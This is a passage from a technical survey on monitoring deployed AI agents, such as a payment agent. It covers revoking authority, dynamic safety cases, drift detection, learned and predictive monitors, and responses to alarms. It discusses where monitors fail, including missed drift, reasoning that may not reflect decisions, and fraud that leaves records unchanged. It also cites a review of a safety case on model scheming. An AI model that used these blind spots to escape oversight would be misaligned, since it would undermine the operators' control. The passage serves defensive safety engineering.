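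When a signal shows a breach, the system should act before the lease runs out. It can raise the epoch, which invalidates every outstanding lease at once. In Shajari's example, the system authorises a trade under epoch 41 and queues it. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, and the epoch rises to 42. When the queued trade reaches the enforcement point, the system refuses it and has to assess it again under the new limit. The agent's authority has shrunk because the evidence for it no longer applies, even though nobody has edited a policy or withdrawn an approval.

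An agent does not have to stop all work when an assumption can no longer be relied on. Shajari's trading agent can move from trading alone to lower limits, then to human approval for each trade, and finally to only making recommendations. While isolation is unconfirmed, the purchasing agent could still read invoices and prepare payments for the manager to send. But the fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. If the company no longer trusts the approval page, asking the manager to approve each payment there adds no protection.

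### Safety cases that change with the evidence

Other industries have longer experience keeping evaluations up to date. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aircraft and nuclear plants have them, and some AI developers now write them too. A traditional safety case changes little until the design changes, but a dynamic safety case connects its claims to measurements from the running system, so people can see when the evidence no longer supports a claim.

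A monitor can check the assumptions behind an evaluation only if someone has stated them and specified what would show that they no longer hold. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers wanted the argument to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. This mattered because the company was working to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumed the model lacked. The reviewers also could not tell whether "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

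The practice is more developed for self-driving cars. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, each attached to a claim in the safety case. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that crossing the threshold means the claim is false, but staying within it doesn't prove the claim true. The standard requires developers to supplement lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, with leading indicators, which can give warning before any harm. For the purchasing agent, a count of wrong payments is a lagging indicator, because it rises only after the money has gone. A count of the agent's blocked attempts to contact other agents could give earlier warning.

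Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. One would report any loss that occurred while all the lower-level indicators looked normal. If Harlow received two payments and every monitor still showed "holds", the company would know that its register lacked an assumption.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate how confidence in a claim should change. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes, *s* failures and a constant *W*, usually 2,

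belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), uncertainty = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*).

Their example is software that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then raise the uncertainty by hand because the test data may not represent real roads. Disbelief, like "failed", comes from evidence against the claim, while uncertainty, like "unknown", comes from a lack of evidence.

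If the system added each new result to these totals, it would respond too slowly, because one more missed cone would lower belief only from 0.9558 to 0.9554. Herd and colleagues therefore use a rule that raises belief gradually while the indicator stays within its threshold and moves belief to disbelief as soon as a violation occurs.

They demonstrated this in a driving simulator, where the position of every cone is known. A real car could not detect which cones it had missed, just as a company may not find out for days which payments were wrong. For indicators that update rarely, they suggest leaving confidence unchanged between updates or gradually giving the old evidence less weight. A payment system needs a firmer rule, because a slow decline in confidence doesn't determine whether to allow the next $500 payment.

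### What people have built so far

Versions of most of these parts exist, but mainly in simulations and specifications. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to validate agents, found that most papers on monitoring describe local safeguards without connecting them to the system's requirements or to records an auditor could use. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), for example, defines a contract that requires rechecking each component's eligibility for a task after a retry or a policy change, but presents it as a minimum for a policy, not as working enforcement software.

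| Work | Built or tested | Proposed only |
|---|---|---|
| Bhadane and colleagues | Controller that replays scripted cases | Use with live agents and business systems |
| Shajari | Prototype that reduces and restores a trading agent's authority and rejects outdated orders before they reach a simulated stockbroker | Other fields, and stronger protection at the point where the trade takes effect |
| Herd and colleagues | Confidence updates in a driving simulator | Use on real roads |
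| Tuan and Sanyal | Generation of test scenarios and a language model that judges results | The software that blocks an agent without a valid certificate |
| Ratiu and colleagues | An argument for how indicators support a safety case | The indicators that check other indicators |
| Dykstra | Design principles | Registers and monitors that follow them |

Shajari's prototype comes closest to linking release tests to a running agent's permissions. It covers one simulated field, and Shajari's totaltrust.ai address suggests a possible commercial interest. Dykstra acknowledges that the mechanisms for detecting a failed assumption and finding the affected claims are still largely unspecified. A company that wants to protect payments this way would have to choose its own signals and find out how long each takes to reveal a failure.

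## How soon a failed assumption is noticed, and what happens next

The damage from a failed assumption depends largely on how many irreversible actions the agent takes before the monitor reacts. Software can check some assumptions exactly, such as those about the model's version or a token's permissions. It has to infer from behaviour whether others still hold, such as those about the kind of work the agent receives or how often it makes mistakes. This inference takes longer and is sometimes wrong.

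### Facts that software can read

If an agent takes irreversible actions at a rate *λ* and the system stops them after a delay *d*, the company's exposure is

*N* = *λd*.

This counts every action taken after the assumption failed, whether or not the action was a mistake.

Suppose the purchasing agent makes 120 payments an hour, each for $500, and a program checks the model's version once an hour. If the developer replaces the model just after a check, the agent makes 120 payments ($60,000) before the next check. Checking every minute reduces this to two payments ($1,000). But if the check only alerts a person, who takes 15 minutes to respond, the agent makes another 30 payments ($15,000). The broker should therefore act on the result without waiting for a person. If it reads the version before every payment, a replacement can affect only a payment already in progress.

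Even an exact version check can miss a change to the model. Zhang and Esposito (2026) point out in *Reliability of AI Agents* that a developer can change the model it serves under a fixed version name. Only the agent's behaviour can then reveal the change.

### Faults that only behaviour reveals

Suppose tests found that the agent gets 1% of payments wrong, and the rate then rises to 5%. One wrong payment proves little, because the old rate also produces some. Sequential change detection adds up the evidence as results arrive. A standard method called CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) keeps a score:

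*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + ln(*p*₁(*x*ₙ)/*p*₀(*x*ₙ))).

Here *p*₁(*x*ₙ) is the probability of the latest result at the 5% error rate, and *p*₀(*x*ₙ) is its probability at the 1% rate. A wrong payment adds about 1.61 to the score and a correct one subtracts about 0.04. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold *H*.

At the higher error rate, the score rises by about 0.041 per payment on average, so detection takes roughly *H*/0.041 payments. If nothing has changed, false alarms are at least *e*^*H* payments apart on average.

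| Threshold *H* | Guaranteed average gap between false alarms | Approximate payments before detection | Wrong payments among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 100 payments | 110 | 6 |
| 6.9 | 1,000 payments | 170 | 8 |
| 9.2 | 10,000 payments | 220 | 11 |

Each tenfold increase in the guaranteed gap between false alarms adds about 56 payments to the delay. A company can choose how to balance delay against false alarms, but it can't minimise both.

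These figures apply only if the monitor gets immediate feedback on whether each payment was wrong. If suppliers take two days to complain, the agent makes another 5,760 payments before the first complaint arrives. About 288 of those payments, worth $144,000 in total, are wrong. Faster feedback would therefore save far more than a better threshold.

### When failures are rare

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built monitors from state machines learned from records of agents' runs. Unlike security automata, which specify what an agent may do, these machines describe what agents usually do. Software labels each message or tool call, for example as "search" or "edit", and the latest label is the current state. The machine includes every transition that appears more than once in the records, but leaves out most that appear only once. The machine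 for SWE-agent, a coding agent, has 25 states.

Failing runs mostly use the same transitions as successful ones, but SWE-agent's failing runs loop about twice as much. The monitor therefore raises an alarm when its measure of looping crosses a threshold. Cho and colleagues replayed 400 recorded runs, 84.3% of which had failed.

| Looping threshold | Failing runs caught | Alarms that were correct | Average point of the alarm |
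|---|---|---|---|
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 59% of the way through |
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 39% of the way through |

The monitor's accuracy at the lower threshold is less impressive than it looks, because an alarm on every run would have been correct 84.3% of the time. The percentages imply that the monitor caught about 287 of the 337 failing runs but also flagged about 45 of the 63 successful ones (roughly 70%).

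Suppose the same monitor, with the same rates, supervises an agent that fails in only 1% of runs. In 1,000 runs, it catches eight or nine of the ten failures and flags about 710 of the 990 successes. Only 1.2% of its alarms are correct, because there are far fewer failures to find.

The higher threshold would catch about one of those ten failures. It raised no false alarms on the 63 successful runs, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%. Cho and colleagues also tried a version of the monitor on three other datasets, and on two of them its alarms were no more accurate than alarms on randomly chosen runs.

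Learned machines are better at recognising unfamiliar work. A machine learned from one dataset matched at most 51% of the steps in another dataset's runs, compared with at least 99.7% in familiar runs. That test was easy because the datasets involved different tools and tasks. The machine also did well when the researchers randomly replaced a tenth of the labels in familiar runs. But it would label both a payment to Harlow and a payment to a fraudster "pay", so it can't replace a check of the account number.

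### Predicting a violation

A monitor that predicts harm could intervene before it happens. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns how likely an agent is to move from one state to another. Each state is a list of true-or-false facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. At each step, the monitor estimates the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if the estimate falls below a threshold *θ*.

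Some of the tests used Apollo, a self-driving system with no language model. At *θ* = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives and gave between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds' warning in seven scenarios that ended in violations. Each estimate took about a tenth of a second, so the shortest warning would have arrived too late. The longest warning in the tests, 38.66 seconds, came at *θ* = 0.7, but at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

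The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, an older model. ProbGuard either stopped the robot or warned the model and let it continue.

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, *θ* = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model, *θ* = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings preserved most of the useful work but left the decision with the model, and one outcome in seven was still unsafe, which is too many for irreversible actions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also learned each set of probabilities from only 30 runs, fewer than they calculated were needed for a statistical guarantee.

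### Changes in written reasoning

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose watching the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor then measures the angle between the average of recent vectors, **p**, and the average from approved runs, **g**:

*D* = 1 − (**g** · **p**)/(‖**g**‖ ‖**p**‖).

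A larger *D* means a larger change. In a simulation that used artificial vectors and no real agents, the monitor correctly separated ten unchanged simulated agents from seven changed ones. The changes were large by design, so the result is little evidence of whether the monitor can detect subtle drift.

The simulation is more useful as a warning about calibration. A common way of setting the threshold is to compare two halves of the approved sample. This method ignores the extra noise in a smaller sample of recent runs, and it wrongly flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest-risk group. Matching the sample sizes fixed this. Delay remains a problem because the recent average covers 100 runs, so a change takes 100 runs to show in full. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj also acknowledge that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

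### Alarms that programs write for themselves

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, tested whether AI agents can write their own assumption monitors. The agents wrote programs to play games, manage a simulated online service and compile reports. The researchers told them to state what each rule in a program relied on and to add a check for it. The researchers then changed the environment and counted a program as failed if its performance fell below half its original level.

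The table covers programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The outcome rule raises an alarm when the program's successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor learns the normal range of many recorded measurements.

| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule | Missed by the general monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, a game | 168 | 52% | 7% | 5% |
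| Kangaroo, a game | 22 | 55% | 9% | 18% |
| Online service | 25 | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| AppWorld reports | 28 | 89% | Not available | 61% |
| Craftax, a game | 8 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

The general monitor has low miss rates but raises many false alarms. In the first three tasks, it raised alarms in 52% to 69% of cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked, compared with at most 11% for the outcome rule. In Craftax, it raised alarms on 68% of days when nothing had changed, which makes it useless there.

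An assumption monitor needs an "unknown" state for checks that have not run. In one Seaquest program, a check tested whether reaching a diver increased the number of divers on board. When Cao and colleagues made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never ran and rescues fell to zero without an alarm. After they also monitored how often each check passed, misses in Seaquest fell to 15%, with false alarms in 4% of normal episodes.

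Codex's new programs also missed fewer failures when Codex was told that only a failed check would call it back. They missed 6% of failures in Seaquest with this explanation, compared with 69% without it. In AppWorld, the rate fell from 95% to zero. Three open-weight models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures in AppWorld. A company should therefore test an agent's checks by deliberately breaking the assumptions they cover.

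Late detection caused programs to lose much of their value, even though Codex could repair most failures. In replays of ten-day Seaquest deployments with a change before day four, programs kept 35% of their normal value if nobody called Codex, 46% if their own checks triggered the call, and 81% if the general monitor did. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer, while still relying on the programs' own checks, would have added only one percentage point.

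### How often to repeat an evaluation

Some changes will escape every monitor, so the company also needs to repeat its evaluations. Zhang and Esposito give a formula for how often. Let *c* be the cost of an evaluation, *q* the variance that drift adds each week to the company's estimate of the agent's reliability, and *κ* the weekly cost of each unit of that variance. If the company evaluates every *T* weeks, the part of its average weekly cost that depends on *T* is approximately

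*c*/*T* + *κqT*/2.

The first term falls as evaluations become less frequent, and the second rises. The total is lowest when

*T** = √(2*c*/(*κq*)).

If an evaluation costs $2,000 and *κq* is $250, the best interval is four weeks. If drift adds variance four times as fast, the interval halves to two weeks.

The formula assumes steady, gradual drift, precise evaluations and a company that acts on the results. It minimises average cost without limiting the worst loss, so a company making irreversible payments may need to evaluate more often.

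Evidence about real drift is scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* classified only 14 of its 262 papers as mainly about whether validation stays valid over time. Zhang and Esposito studied an agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings scored between March and August 2026. They estimate that after about five weeks without an evaluation (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks), the company could no longer rule out a change as large as the biggest one it had seen around a software release.

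The agent's scores moved in a few jumps, and most of the movement came between the releases in the company's records. A fixed interval is therefore a rough guide, and checking only the version would not have been enough. Changes in scoring can also look like drift. Two reviewers of the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, and when the stricter one joined, a real improvement did not show in the raw scores.

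A related formula gives the distance between checks within one run. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, assume that each step is correct with probability at least *p* if the earlier steps were. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch at or above *τ*, the stretch can contain at most

*L** = ⌊ln *τ*/ln *p*⌋

steps. With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, that is 13 steps. A 50% chance is far too low before an irreversible payment. If the company requires 99%, *L** is zero, so even one unchecked step is too many. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the limit is ten.

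### Changes that leave the record identical

Suppose a fraudster takes over Harlow's bank account. The invoice, the account number, the manager's approval and the provider's receipt are exactly what they would be for an honest payment. Li and colleagues prove that no monitor can be right in both cases if two premises hold:

- The two cases leave the same internal record, although the assumption holds in one and has failed in the other.
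- The monitor reads only that record.

A monitor that receives the same input in both cases gives the same answer, so it is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because a monitor that raises an alarm with probability *a* gives a false alarm with probability *a* in the honest case and misses the fraud with probability 1 − *a* in the fraudulent case.

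If the company phones Harlow on a number it already had, the second premise no longer holds, because the monitor now has evidence from outside the internal record. The first premise is still true, because the invoice and the other documents haven't changed. The call helps only if the answer would be different in the two cases. If the fraudster also controls Harlow's phone, the company needs another source.

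In Cao and colleagues' Seaquest tests, the records contained evidence of most of the failures that the programs' own checks missed, but the checks didn't use it. Better checks can catch failures like these, but not failures that leave no evidence in the records.

### Choosing a response

When an alarm sounds, the company can restrict the agent in four ways, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Example | Payments already under way |
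|---|---|---|
| Narrow the permissions | The agent may pay only established suppliers, up to $100 | The broker applies the new limits to its queue |
| Require approval | The manager approves every payment | Queued payments wait for a new approval |
| Switch to a simpler trusted controller | A fixed program pays only invoices that match a purchase order | The program takes over the queue, with the original idempotency keys |
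| Halt | Nobody pays through this system | The queue stops, and a person deals with unfinished work |

None of these responses can recall a payment that the provider has already made. As with any revocation, they can stop a queued payment only if the broker or the provider refuses requests that rely on the old authority.

The simpler controller needs the original keys so that it doesn't repeat a payment whose outcome is unknown. Like any fallback, it also must not rely on whatever has failed, such as an altered supplier directory. The risk with halting is that it can leave a job half done, with Harlow paid but no entry in the accounts.

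The response to an alarm should depend on how reliable the alarm is. If only 1.2% of alarms are correct and acting on a correct one saves $500, responding to an alarm saves about $6 on average. That may justify a quick review, though hundreds of them would cause approval fatigue. It would not justify halting all payments for a day. If the monitor directly detects that the agent has gained access to a second bank account, the company should stop payments at once.

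Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj use two levels of response. A moderate change in an agent's reasoning triggers a human review while the agent keeps working. If the change is large, or the review takes too long, the agent and every agent that depends on it are quarantined. In their simulation, one failure blocked six other agents.

An agent with irreversible powers should need approval for each action until its review ends. The review can last two days for the highest-risk agents, enough time for the purchasing agent to make 5,760 payments. Letting an agent continue without these approvals during a review is reasonable if its work is reversible.

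### Restoring the agent's authority

What the company must establish before it lifts a restriction depends on the response:

- **Narrower permissions:** the evaluation covers the wider permissions under current conditions.
- **Approval for every payment:** the agent's proposals are accurate enough before the manager corrects them.
- **A simpler controller:** the agent has passed its tests again, and it has an up-to-date record of what the controller paid.
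- **A halt:** the company has found and fixed the cause, established the outcome of every pending payment and repeated the full evaluation.

In Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's design, an agent must pass full validation before it leaves quarantine. If its underlying model has changed, the company also discards the old record of normal reasoning and builds a new one. For the highest-risk agents, the new record must draw on at least 500 samples.

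A halted agent makes no payments, so a period without payment errors doesn't show that it has recovered. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs about 299 correct payments in a row, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05. The agent can propose these payments on test invoices or with the manager's approval, as long as they resemble its real work.

The standard for repair must also suit the task. Cao and colleagues counted a program as repaired once it recovered half its original performance. That is enough to measure repair in a game, but not to let an agent make payments again.
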